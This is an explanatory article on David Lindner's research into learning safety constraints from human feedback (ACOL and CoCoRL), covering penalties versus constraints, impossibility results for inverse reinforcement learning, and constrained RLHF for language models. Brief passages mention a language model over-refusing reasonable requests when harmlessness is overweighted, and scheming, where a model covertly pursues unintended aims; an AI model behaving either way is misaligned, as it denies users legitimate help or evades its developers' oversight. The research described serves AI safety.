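# David Lindner's work on learning preference and safety constraints from human input

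## The problem and the two papers

Constraint learning is the study of how a machine learning system can learn, from people's judgements or behaviour, which limits it must respect. David Lindner worked on it as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich and published two papers on it with colleagues, in 2022 and 2024. Both papers separate a system's goals from its constraints and are about learning the constraints.

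Driving is the example Lindner uses most. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) imagine a car manufacturer that has several ready-made controllers, programs that drive the car, and wants the one that reaches a destination fastest. The manufacturer can measure each controller's travel time in a simulator, but it has no formula for whether passengers would feel safe and comfortable. It has to ask drivers and passengers, and would like to ask them as little as possible. Similarly, a cookie maker who wants a low-calorie recipe that at least 95% of customers like can calculate the calories from the ingredients, but has to bake the cookies and have people taste them to find out whether they like them. In the slides for their conference talk, Lindner and colleagues give the simpler example of someone who asks a car to drive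 to the grocery store without saying that it should follow the driving rules.

A designer could try to write all of this into one score by hand, but that often goes wrong. Lindner's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), cites a review by Knox and colleagues of scores researchers proposed for self-driving cars. Many of the scores failed basic consistency checks. Some left out things that matter to any driver, some had loopholes that a learning system could exploit, and some included extra terms, meant to speed up learning, that could lead to unsafe driving.

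### Rewards, costs and thresholds

A reward function scores behaviour, and the system tries to make the total score as large as possible. A cost function also assigns numbers to behaviour, for instance 1 for every moment a car is too close to another vehicle and 0 otherwise, but the system only has to keep the total at or below a threshold. A cost function and its threshold together make a constraint. A car that already keeps its distance gains nothing by doubling it, and can prioritise arriving sooner.

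A policy is a rule, possibly random, that fixes what to do in each situation. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, look for good policies in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions under limits. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \xi_j\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,n.$$

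Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the system takes. The function $r$ is the reward, $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the costs and $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ are their thresholds. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the possible outcomes of following the policy. The goal is to collect as much discounted reward as possible on average while keeping the average discounted total of each cost at or below its threshold.

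A policy counts as safe in this model if its average cost is within the threshold, even if some drives exceed it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the cost is the one for driving too close, and the threshold is 1. A drive in which the car comes too close at the start and again ten steps later has a cost of $1+0.9^{10}$, or about 1.35, which is over the threshold. But a policy that leads to this drive half the time and a faultless one the other half has an average cost of about 0.67, so it counts as safe. A designer who wants to rule out driving too close altogether has to set the threshold to zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the car has no chance of coming too close.

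To learn a cost, a system needs something to build it from. Both papers use features, measured properties of behaviour such as speed or distance to other cars, and take each cost to be a weighted sum of them. The learner can measure the features but does not know the weights. For a whole policy, the relevant quantities are the feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates. If $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ is the list of these totals and $\phi_j$ the list of weights for cost $j$, each constraint in the formula above shrinks to

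$$\phi_j^{\top}\,\mathbf{f}(\pi)\le \xi_j .$$

Each policy is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and each constraint is a flat boundary with the permitted policies on one side. The policies on the permitted side of every boundary form the safe set.

This assumes nothing when there are finitely many situations and actions, because each situation-action pair can be its own feature. But on a real road, somebody has to choose the features, and no method of this kind can learn a limit on something that none of them measures. Lindner accepts this in the thesis and expects that learning the features will matter more as applications grow more complex.

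The 2022 paper deals with a simpler case than the full CMDP. The learner picks one option from a finite list, and each option has a single set of feature values. Researchers call each option an arm, after the lever of a slot machine, and they call the task of choosing among arms a bandit problem. In the manufacturer's case, each controller is an arm.

### Learning from people

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward. When nobody can write the reward down, developers commonly get it from people in one of two ways. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an expert's demonstrations and infers a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. Demonstrations alone never determine the reward, because a reward that is the same for every action makes any behaviour optimal. Each IRL method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the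 candidates, such as preferring the reward under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by the widest margin. In the second method, people rate the system's behaviour, label it good or bad, or pick the better of two attempts. A model learns to predict these judgements, and the system trains with the predictions as its reward. Developers have used this method to train language models to summarise text, follow instructions and hold a conversation. Lindner counts both methods as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

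Learning from human input usually produces a single reward function. Lindner objects that people tend to have several objectives at once, and that some of these limit behaviour rather than add to a total. A designer can still write a limit into the reward as a penalty, but a penalty that is the right size for one task may be the wrong size for the next.

### How the papers fit together

The thesis is about how to learn from human feedback with less data and how to learn constraints from such feedback. The first half covers data efficiency, and only for learning rewards. Its guiding idea is that a learner should choose questions that help it find a good policy, rather than try to learn an accurate reward for every situation. The second half covers constraints and consists of the two papers, the later of which was still a preprint when Lindner submitted the thesis in 2023.

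Sebastian Tschiatschek of the University of Vienna, Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research in Cambridge and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-authored both papers. Xin Chen, also at ETH, co-authored the 2024 paper. Krause and Hofmann supervised Lindner's doctorate, and his acknowledgements describe Tschiatschek as an unofficial third advisor.

The 2022 paper's method, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), selects which options to ask people about when the goal is known. The 2024 method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), infers shared limits from the behaviour of people who respected them while pursuing their own goals.

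| | ACOL (2022) | CoCoRL (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The options, their features and the reward | The features, the new goal to pursue, and that every demonstration is safe |
| Unknown | The weights in the constraint, and possibly its threshold | The costs, how many there are, their thresholds, and the goals behind the demonstrations |
| What people supply | Judgements on the options that the method selects | Demonstrations of safe behaviour |
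| May limits be broken while learning? | Yes, for example in a simulator; the final choice has to respect them | The demonstrations never break them, and the method needs no unsafe examples |
| Guarantee | With a probability set in advance, the method returns the best option that respects the limit, after a bounded number of questions | Every policy in the estimated safe set respects all the limits, if the feature expectations are exact; with enough varied, near-optimal demonstrations, the best of these policies matches the best safe policy there is |

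Which method applies depends mostly on which data is easiest to collect. A manufacturer that can state its goal and show simulated drives to a panel of passengers has the problem that ACOL addresses. It can safely let a bad controller fail in the simulator and learn from the failure. Another manufacturer may have no panel but many recordings of careful drivers, who had different destinations and were not all in the same hurry. It can use CoCoRL without knowing what each driver was trying to do, provided it knows, or is willing to assume, that they all followed the same rules. CoCoRL needs this assumption because its safety guarantee fails if some of the demonstrations were unsafe.

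The two kinds of data could also be used together. Developers often learn an initial reward model from demonstrations and then improve it with other feedback. Lindner suggests doing the same for constraints, using CoCoRL to learn an initial model and ACOL to refine it with questions, but he leaves this to future work.

### Lindner's reasons

Lindner gives an everyday reason for the work and a much larger one. The everyday reason, given in his thesis, is that constraints are "a particularly natural representation of human preferences", especially in safety-critical applications. Drivers, for example, care about safety, comfort and efficiency, but they usually want to arrive as quickly as they can while driving safely, rather than find the best blend of the three. He writes only that the results "suggest" that treating preferences as constraints can lead to safer policies.

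In the 2022 paper's broader impact statement, Lindner and colleagues connect the work to misspecified objectives, which leave out or misstate part of what the designer wanted, so a system can score well and still behave badly. They think methods that learn people's preferences from little data could help avoid this, and that focusing on constraints might make such learning more robust and easier to interpret. They grant that people could misuse the methods, but are optimistic on balance. The paper's experiments bear on robustness, but they do not test whether people find a learned constraint easier to understand than a learned reward.

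The larger reason appears in *David Lindner*, a profile from his years at ETH written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Lindner sees a "non-negligible chance" that very capable AI systems will arrive in the coming decades and could pose an existential risk, and he attributes much of that risk to "the difficulty of specifying objectives for very capable systems". Systems that learn from human preferences are one answer, but he thinks they have to scale and stay competitive, so he wanted them to need less human data. He was writing about learning rewards and did not mention constraints, but the reasoning seems to apply to them too, since limits can be as hard to write down as goals. Neither paper tests this reasoning on a very capable system. The experiments use synthetic problems, small grid worlds and driving simulators.

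Lindner now works on AI alignment at Google DeepMind. His subjects there include ways to detect and prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, according to *David Lindner*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS. On his homepage, *Researcher at Google DeepMind*, he still lists learning from human feedback "safely and sample efficiently" among his interests, without naming constraints. In the thesis, he wrote that his work on rewards and constraints still needed extended studies with human participants, which he identified as the main gap between it and real applications.

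## Why a limit is not just a penalty in the reward

A designer can do without constraints by subtracting the cost from the reward and having the system maximise the difference:

$$r-\lambda c .$$

With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the system takes on one more unit of cost whenever that brings in more than $\lambda$ units of reward. A constraint rules out any cost over the threshold, no matter how much reward it would bring.

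A price has to match what is at stake. Suppose option A breaks the limit, and option B respects it but earns less reward. The system prefers B only if

$$\lambda>\frac{r_A-r_B}{c_A-c_B}.$$

The top of the fraction depends on the task, and even on the units used to measure reward. If a designer starts counting travel time in seconds instead of minutes, every difference in reward becomes 60 times as large, so the weight has to grow by the same factor, but the threshold can stay the same.

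### One weight for three tasks

Take an invented car whose cost must not exceed 1, in three situations:

| Situation | Options, as (reward, cost) | Best option with cost at most 1 | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal road | Tailgate (10, 3), drive normally (8, 1), stop (0, 0) | Drive normally | Between 1 and 8 |
| Blocked road | Force a way through (10, 2), stop (0, 0.5) | Stop | Above 6.67 |
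| New goal | Pull over (3, 1), stay in lane (0, 0) | Pull over | Below 3 |

With a weight of 2, normal driving scores 8 − 2 = 6 on the normal road and tailgating scores 10 − 6 = 4, so the car behaves well. On the blocked road, with the same weight, forcing a way through scores 6 and stopping scores −1, so the car drives at the obstacle. It stops only if $10-2\lambda$ is less than $-0.5\lambda$, which requires a weight $\lambda$ above 6.67. But with a weight of 7, pulling over scores 3 − 7 = −4, so the car stays in its lane and ignores its new goal. No single weight works in all three situations, while the limit "cost at most 1" leads to a good choice in each. A designer who tested only the first two would settle on a weight between 6.67 and 8 and would not find out that it fails in the third.

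A very large penalty weight does work for absolute prohibitions. If the threshold is zero and the car can always avoid the penalized behavior entirely, the permitted options incur no penalty, and the designer can make the others as unattractive as necessary. But many limits allow some of the penalized behavior. A car has to come fairly close to others to change lanes in traffic, and a huge penalty discourages that too.

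Lindner had already studied a similar problem in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021). The paper examines methods that subtract a penalty from the reward when a system changes the world, so that the system avoids damage its designer forgot to mention. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. When small actions have large, unpredictable effects, almost any action takes the world far from the baseline. The system then does nothing unless the weight is small, and a small weight may allow real damage. The paper also divides the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how to behave whatever the task is. The constraints in Lindner's later papers do much the same job as the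 second part, but they are separate from the reward.

### The driving experiment

In their 2022 paper, Lindner and colleagues compared penalties and constraints in a driving simulator with a three-lane highway. In the base scenario, the car earned reward for staying near a target speed. In the second, it earned reward for moving to the right-hand lane instead. In the third, it again earned reward for staying near the target speed, but three vehicles blocked the road.

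The cost was the same in all three. Getting too close to other cars had the largest weight, 0.8, followed by driving backwards at 0.5. Leaving the street and speeding had weights of 0.3 each, and poor position or alignment in the lane had very small weights. The threshold was 1.

The researchers tried a range of penalty weights in each scenario. For each weight, they searched for the sequence of 20 steering and acceleration commands with the highest penalised reward, and recorded its reward and cost separately. They also ran a version of the search that treated the cost as a constraint. This version favoured low-cost candidates until enough of them respected the limit, then ranked those that did by reward alone.

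Each scenario needed a different penalty weight to get the best result within the limit. A penalty that suited the base scenario was too strong in the second, where the car failed to pull over, and too weak in the third, where it tried to drive through the blockage to keep up its speed. With the constraint, the car pulled over in the second scenario and stopped in front of the vehicles in the third, without any adjustment. In every scenario, the car earned less reward with even the smallest weight that kept it within the limit than it did with the constraint.

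This is good evidence that one fixed weight is a poor substitute for one fixed limit. It is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers wrote the cost and the threshold themselves and gave the correct cost to both versions, so neither had to learn anything from human judgements. They also defined safe driving as a cost of at most 1, which the constrained search was built to achieve. The results therefore don't show whether passengers' views of good driving take the form of a limit.

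### Options that no weight selects

The lower reward at the smallest safe weight has two possible explanations. The researchers tried only certain weights, and one in between might have done better. A weighted sum can also miss the best permitted option whatever the weight.

Suppose heavy traffic reduces the reward for normal driving in the invented example from 8 to 3, so that the options are tailgating (10, 3), driving normally (3, 1) and stopping (0, 0). Normal driving beats stopping only if the weight is below 3, and it beats tailgating only if the weight is above 3.5, so no weight makes the car drive normally. It tailgates at weights below 3.33 and stops at higher ones. Under the rule "cost at most 1", the car still drives normally.

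On a graph with cost along the bottom and reward up the side, normal driving now lies below the straight line from stopping to tailgating. A weighted sum can select only options on the upper edge of such a graph, so it cannot select normal driving. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with a continuous range of options. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$, where $\sin x$ equals the limit. But minimising $\cos x+\lambda\sin x$ always gives one end of the range. Weights $\lambda$ below 1 give $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and weights above 1 give $x=0$, which stays far inside the limit but has the worst possible value of $\cos x$.

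Random policies can fill such gaps. A car that tailgates on one trip in three and otherwise stays put has an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 3.33. In a CMDP, this policy counts as safe and better than driving normally. At a weight of exactly 3.33, it also gets the highest penalised score, which is zero. Always tailgating gets the same score, so the penalty does not favour the safe policy.

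### Two impossibility results

In the 2024 paper, Lindner and colleagues use a tie of this kind to prove two results about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their example has one situation and two actions. One cost counts how often the system takes the first action, the other counts how often it takes the second, and each has a threshold of one half. For example, a delivery van choosing between two residential streets might be allowed to use each on at most half of its trips. The only policy within both limits is to choose each street half the time.

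The first result concerns a single demonstrator. When IRL is applied to the van's even split of trips, it searches for a reward that makes this split optimal. If one street had a higher reward, using it every time would be better than splitting the trips, so the two rewards must be equal. But then using the first street every time is also optimal, and that breaks a limit. Every reward that IRL could infer in this example therefore has an unsafe optimal policy. This happens because a problem without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the optimal policies of a CMDP may all be random.

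The second result concerns two demonstrators who share the limits but have different rewards. The first values both streets at 1. The second values the first street at 0 and the second street at 1. Both split their trips evenly, because nothing else is allowed. Suppose a learner knows both rewards and wants to add one shared term, $\hat c$, that makes both demonstrators' behaviour optimal. For each of them, the two streets must come out equal:

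$$1+\hat c(a_1)=1+\hat c(a_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0+\hat c(a_1)=1+\hat c(a_2).$$

The first equation requires $\hat c$ to be the same for both streets, and the second requires it to differ by 1. No shared penalty can satisfy both equations, even though the two demonstrators obey the same limits.

These existence results show that IRL and shared penalties can fail, but not how often they do. The first also shows only that some optimal policy is unsafe. A system that broke the tie by tossing a fair coin on every trip would stay within the limits.

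The example also works when more than one policy is permitted. If each street could take up to 60% of the trips, the second demonstrator would use the preferred street 60% of the time, and both arguments would still hold. But the example does require every safe policy to be random. If the best safe policy is deterministic, IRL may well find a reward that makes it the only optimal policy.

### What a well-chosen penalty can do

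For one fixed task, however, a suitable weight usually exists, which answers much of this argument. Mathematicians call this weight the Lagrange multiplier, and it measures how much extra reward a slightly looser limit would bring. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in convex problems, which have no gaps like the one in the traffic example, the best permitted solution also gets the best penalised score when the weight equals the multiplier. Allowing random policies removes the gaps from a CMDP, so the same result holds there, apart from the problem of ties.

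Many algorithms for constrained problems raise the penalty weight while the system is over its threshold and lower the weight when the system is below it. A constrained problem therefore still has a penalty weight, but the algorithm works it out from the threshold and can do so again when the task changes.

A person may have to train a model many times to find the right penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to drop at least half of its parameters. Coming close to that target took seven full training runs with different weights, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. They also argue that penalties make developers less accountable, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a threshold has moved. They limit their case to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty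 may suit a softer preference better.

If a suitable weight exists for each task, it might be simpler to learn limits as penalties than as separate constraints. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) tested this in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods for inferring constraints from experts ran three nested procedures, which searched for a cost, adjusted a multiplier and trained a policy. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the set of candidate cost functions usually includes every positive multiple of each function in it. The learner can therefore search directly for the product of multiplier and cost, which is ordinary IRL with the known reward added.

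They compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, whose limits were mostly bans on certain positions. Plain IRL collected about as much reward before its first violation as the standard method with a separate multiplier, or more, and it broke the limits less often on nearly every summary measure. With three changes to make training more stable, IRL also did significantly better on reward. In another test on one robot, some of the expert demonstrations were unsafe. Both methods kept violations near zero, and IRL had a clear advantage in reward only when 20% of the demonstrations were unsafe, not at 50% or 80%.

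Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that IRL is always better. Results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies. A ban on certain positions is also close to an absolute prohibition, which a large penalty handles well. Still, the experiments suggest that learning a limit does not always require a specialized method. They do not contradict the impossibility result about shared penalties, because each learner had demonstrations of one task with one known reward.

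The two groups agree about transfer. Hugessen and colleagues write that a cost learned through IRL can serve as a constraint in a new task, but that the new task needs a new multiplier to set the scale of the penalty. Lindner and colleagues suspect that wrong scaling also explains their 2024 driving tests, where penalties learned by IRL led to many more violations after the goal changed. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also states that, although a penalising reward can teach safety implicitly, explicit safety is essential if learned rewards are to transfer efficiently.

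Learned constraints also transfer poorly when the physics changes. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), methods that infer constraints from experts tend to learn which states make failure unavoidable, rather than which states are failures. For a car, these include being too close to an obstacle to brake in time, and the distance needed depends on the road. A limit learned from drivers on dry asphalt would be too loose on ice. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations under different physical conditions and combining the limits learned from each.

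### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Developers of language models have a similar choice. People want answers that are helpful and harmless, but the two can conflict, for instance when a user asks for help with something dangerous. The usual training method combines both into a single reward. Too much weight on harmlessness may make the model refuse reasonable requests, and too little may lead it to produce unsafe answers.

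In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which treats helpfulness and harm separately. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), people compare pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harm judgements train a cost model. The language model then learns to maximise reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero. Because the limit applies to the average, as in a CMDP, very harmless answers can offset a few harmful ones.

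Chittepu and colleagues describe their method as an extension of Safe RLHF. They worry that a model can meet the limit on its training data but exceed it elsewhere. They therefore set aside some of the prompts and train on the rest with a stricter limit, adding a safety margin to the average cost that grows with the spread of the costs. They then run the model on the held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost. The method returns the model if the bound is within the limit and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

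They prove that the chance of returning an unsafe model is no higher than a level the developer sets in advance. The proof assumes that the average of the measured costs follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in training. It also relies on the cost model to identify harmful answers, so the guarantee does not cover types of answers that the cost model scores incorrectly.

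The experiments used three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 compared answers from two versions of Llama 3.2, one trained with each method. It rated the new method's answers more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%. The rest were ties.

The researchers also tested the guarantee on the smallest model, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. None of 30 training runs returned an unsafe model, which is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%. In another test, they compared the new method with Safe RLHF at five increasingly strict limits, training only one model per method at each limit. Safe RLHF's models exceeded the two strictest limits, while the new method's models met all five.

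Both methods in these comparisons treat harm as a constraint. The results therefore support adding a safety margin and a final test, but they do not show how either method would compare with a single reward that includes a well-tuned penalty.

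## Asking people about limits when the goal is known

The manufacturer looking for the fastest comfortable controller has to decide which controllers to show to passengers, and how often. Lindner and colleagues call this type of problem constrained linear best-arm identification. An arm with feature values $x$ has reward $\theta^\top x$ and cost $\phi^\top x$. The learner knows the features and the reward weights $\theta$, but not the cost weights $\phi$. With each query it picks one arm and receives that arm's cost plus random noise. Its task is to find

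$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\ \theta^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi^\top x\le\xi$$

with as few queries as possible, and with a chance of error no higher than a chosen level $\delta$, such as 5%. If the threshold $\xi$ is also unknown, the learner can estimate it as one more weight, on a feature that has the same value for every arm.

The learner may query arms that break the limit, as long as its final choice doesn't. It also doesn't need to classify every arm, because once it has established that passengers accept one controller, it can ignore all the slower ones.

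### How ACOL chooses its questions

Because the arms share features, an answer about one arm also carries information about others. ACOL estimates the weights by least squares, which means it picks the $\hat\phi$ whose predicted costs have the smallest total squared distance from the answers. It then puts an interval around each arm's predicted cost:

$$\hat\phi^\top x\ \pm\ b\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x},\qquad A=\sum_i x_i x_i^\top .$$

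The sum runs over the arms $x_i$ queried so far. The square root is large for arms whose features the queries have barely covered, and it shrinks as answers come in. The factor $b$ grows with the number of arms and the certainty required, so that with high probability every interval contains the true cost.

ACOL uses the intervals to rule arms out of further investigation:

- If the whole interval is above the threshold, the arm is almost certainly forbidden.
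- If the whole interval is at or below the threshold, the arm is almost certainly permitted.
- If an arm earns less than one that is almost certainly permitted, it cannot be the answer, whatever its cost.

The remaining arms are uncertain. ACOL divides its next queries among the arms to minimize the largest uncertainty in this group. When the group is empty, it returns the permitted arm with the highest reward.

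Suppose three controllers take 18, 20 and 25 minutes to reach the destination. If the answers show that the 20-minute controller is acceptable, ACOL drops the 25-minute one without determining whether passengers like it. The only remaining question is whether the 18-minute controller is acceptable.

ACOL works in rounds. It fixes all of a round's queries at the start and does not use the answers until the round is over. Round $t$ has enough queries to shrink the interval of every uncertain arm to a width of at most $2^{-t}$. This maximum width halves each round, so each round needs roughly four times as many queries as the one before if the same arms remain uncertain.

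After each round, ACOL updates its lists of permitted and forbidden arms but discards the answers themselves, because the formula for the intervals holds only if the choice of queries did not depend on the answers used in the estimate. If a few unlucky answers make a good arm look bad and the learner stops asking about it, no later answers correct the estimate, and an interval that ignores this will be too narrow. If each round is four times as long as the last, the learner loses relatively little data, since all the earlier rounds together are only about a third as long as the final one.

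A greedy variant, G-ACOL, keeps every answer. It queries the uncertain arm with the widest interval and checks after each answer whether it can stop. This requires intervals that stay valid when queries depend on earlier answers, and the known ones are wider by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features. Because the number of queries grows with the square of the width, G-ACOL's guarantee is weaker by a factor of roughly $d$.

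### How many questions are necessary

Any method has to tell the real problem apart from similar problems with a different answer. A small change in the cost weights can alter the answer in two ways. It can make the best permitted arm forbidden, or it can make a forbidden arm with a higher reward permitted. The costs of arms with lower rewards are irrelevant as long as $x^*$ stays permitted. Lindner and colleagues therefore measure the difficulty of a problem by

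$$H=\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{x:\ \theta^\top x\ge\theta^\top x^*}\ \frac{x^\top A_\lambda^{-1}x}{(\xi-\phi^\top x)^2},\qquad A_\lambda=\sum_x\lambda(x)\,xx^\top ,$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the share of queries that goes to arm $x$. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about an arm's cost, and the bottom is the squared distance between that cost and the limit. An arm half as far from the limit is four times as hard to settle. If the noise has variance 1, a method needs at least $2\log(1/2.4\delta)\,H$ queries on average, which is about $4.2H$ for a 5% chance of error.

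One of the paper's test problems shows how much the choice of queries matters. It has ten features and eleven arms. Each of the first nine arms has a value of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the rest. The last two have values of 0.95 and 1.05 on the tenth feature, which alone determines both reward and cost. The threshold is 1, so the arm at 0.95 is the answer and the arm at 1.05 is forbidden. The other nine are permitted but earn nothing. Only the last two arms affect $H$, and each is 0.05 from the limit. The difficulty term then depends on the allocation as follows:

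| How the learner divides its queries | Difficulty term |
|---|---|
| All on the arm at 1.05 | $1/0.05^2=400$ |
| Half on each of the last two arms | About 440 |
| Equally among all eleven arms | About 2,400 |
| Equally among the ten features | 4,000 |

G-Allocation, in the last row, minimises the largest uncertainty over all the arms. It does worse than an equal split among the arms because only one in ten of its queries concerns the tenth feature, compared with two in eleven for the equal split. ACOL also starts with G-Allocation, since every arm is uncertain at first. But the first nine arms have a cost of 0, far below the threshold, so they drop out after one round. All later queries can then go to the tenth feature.

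Lindner and colleagues prove that ACOL finds the right arm with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their upper bound on its number of queries has the same form as $H$, except that it takes the maximum over all arms and includes extra constant and logarithmic factors. In the example, this wider maximum is 409 instead of 400.

Both difficulty terms are at most $d/C^2$, where $C$ is the distance from the limit to the nearest arm's cost. They reach this value when no arm's features are a combination of the others' and all arms are equally close to the limit. In this worst case, the guarantees for ACOL and G-Allocation both match the lower bound apart from the extra factors, so there is no reason to prefer ACOL. ACOL's advantage is on easier problems, where it can stop asking about most arms early.

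ACOL's guarantee does not match the lower bound on every problem. If the nine irrelevant arms also had costs 0.05 below the limit, $H$ would still be 400, but the term in ACOL's guarantee would rise to 4,000. A learner cannot skip these arms at the start, because it does not yet know which arms earn less than the answer.

The extra factors are also large. For the original example with a 5% chance of error and noise of variance 1, the lower bound is about 1,700 queries. ACOL's guarantee allows for five rounds, which total about 127,000 queries under the formula for their lengths.

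### Tests on synthetic problems

Lindner and colleagues tested ACOL on the problem above, varying the number of features and the distance to the limit. They also generated random problems by drawing arms from the surface of a sphere and placing the limit so that it was hard to tell the two closest arms apart. They compared ACOL with G-Allocation, uniform querying and an oracle that knows the true costs and uses them to choose the best queries. No real learner could do this, but the oracle's results show how much room there is for improvement.

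Every method found the right arm, so the researchers compare the median number of queries over 30 random seeds. ACOL came close to the oracle and needed fewer queries than G-Allocation and uniform querying in all cases. Adding irrelevant features increased the number of queries for those two methods but not for ACOL. G-ACOL did worse than ACOL when it used the wider intervals that its guarantee requires.

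The researchers then replaced the theoretical interval width with a much smaller one, chosen after a little tuning on the first problem. This reduced the number of queries by orders of magnitude, and the methods still always found the right arm. G-ACOL was usually the best of the tuned methods, but on the random problems, a simpler rule that queries the uncertain arm with the highest reward did better.

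Another experiment measured how many more queries a learner needs if it must stay safe while learning. Amani and colleagues and Moradipari and colleagues had developed methods that query only arms already known to be permitted. Lindner and colleagues adapted this approach to known rewards and compared it with G-ACOL on ten arms with one feature, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and a limit at 0.25. The safe approach needed far more queries because the forbidden arms are the most informative here. A larger feature value makes the unknown weight easier to estimate from noisy answers, so one answer about an arm at 1 gives as much information as 16 answers about an arm at 0.25.

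The safe approach got stuck on the other test problems because they lack a connected set of safe arms through which it could expand step by step. It is not a worse method in general, since it solves a harder problem, and someone testing drugs on patients cannot use ACOL. For such cases, Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, give a method for finding the best safe option without breaking the limits along the way. They assume that the learner can vary each dimension separately, which it cannot do with a fixed list of controllers.

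### The driving task

For the driving task, the researchers computed a set of controllers in advance and used them as the arms. The reward was the known goal, such as staying near a target speed, and ACOL had to learn the constraint from yes-or-no answers about whether a drive was acceptable.

A program, not real people, generated these answers at random from the cost function the researchers had written for their comparison of penalties and constraints. They rescaled the costs to lie between −1 and 1, and a drive with cost $c$ received the answer "unacceptable" with probability $(1+c)/2$. If the limit is at 0, a drive exactly on the limit gets each answer half the time.

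Close cases therefore need a very large number of answers. A drive with a cost of −0.01 is acceptable, but 49.5% of the answers about it are wrong. Telling that apart from an even split with 95% confidence takes nearly 40,000 answers about that drive alone.

ACOL needed about 100,000 queries to find the best controller in the base scenario, fewer than any other method with a guarantee. With tuned intervals, the best methods needed only about 1,000, but they lost the guarantee. In the experiments, the tuned methods always returned the right controller once the intervals were wide enough, but the researchers could check this only because they knew the true constraint. A manufacturer would have to choose the width without that knowledge, and intervals that are too narrow can lead to an unsafe choice.

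If a passenger takes 30 seconds to watch and judge a drive, 1,000 answers take a little over eight hours and 100,000 take more than 800 hours. A panel could give 1,000 answers, but 100,000 is unrealistic for choosing one controller, so people could use only the version of ACOL without a guarantee.

The proof of the guarantee also assumes that each answer is the true cost plus independent noise, which may not hold for real answers. A passenger who dislikes a drive will probably dislike it again, so asking the same person repeatedly adds little information. Asking different people helps, but the method then learns their average opinion, and a drive that is acceptable on average may still frighten some passengers.

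ACOL also assumes a single constraint, whose cost is a weighted sum of given features. A single weighted sum lets good behaviour on one feature offset bad behaviour on another, which is wrong if comfort and safety each have their own minimum. Lindner and colleagues expect their theory to extend to several linear constraints, but they did not carry out the extension.

### Related and later methods

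*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) handles several constraints and does not assume that the reward is known. Each query returns a noisy reward and a noisy value for each constraint. As with ACOL, the learner may try unsafe arms while learning.

BESIDE, the method Camilleri and colleagues propose, has to divide its effort between learning whether an arm is safe and learning whether it is better than the alternatives. Either answer can be enough to eliminate an arm. If an arm is very unsafe, the learner doesn't need a precise estimate of its reward, and if another arm is safe and has a much higher reward, the learner doesn't need to know whether the first arm is safe. Camilleri and colleagues prove that choosing queries for only one of these purposes isn't enough. In one of their examples, a learner that chooses queries only to compare rewards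 needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ queries, whereas BESIDE needs about $1/\epsilon^2$.

Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the user sets. BESIDE returns an arm whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best safe arm's and whose costs exceed their limits by at most $\epsilon$. The final choice may therefore be slightly unsafe, unless the designer tightens the limits beforehand. ACOL has no such tolerance, but it may need a huge number of queries when an arm is very close to the limit. BESIDE's guarantee matches the best possible one in the worst case, but not on every problem.

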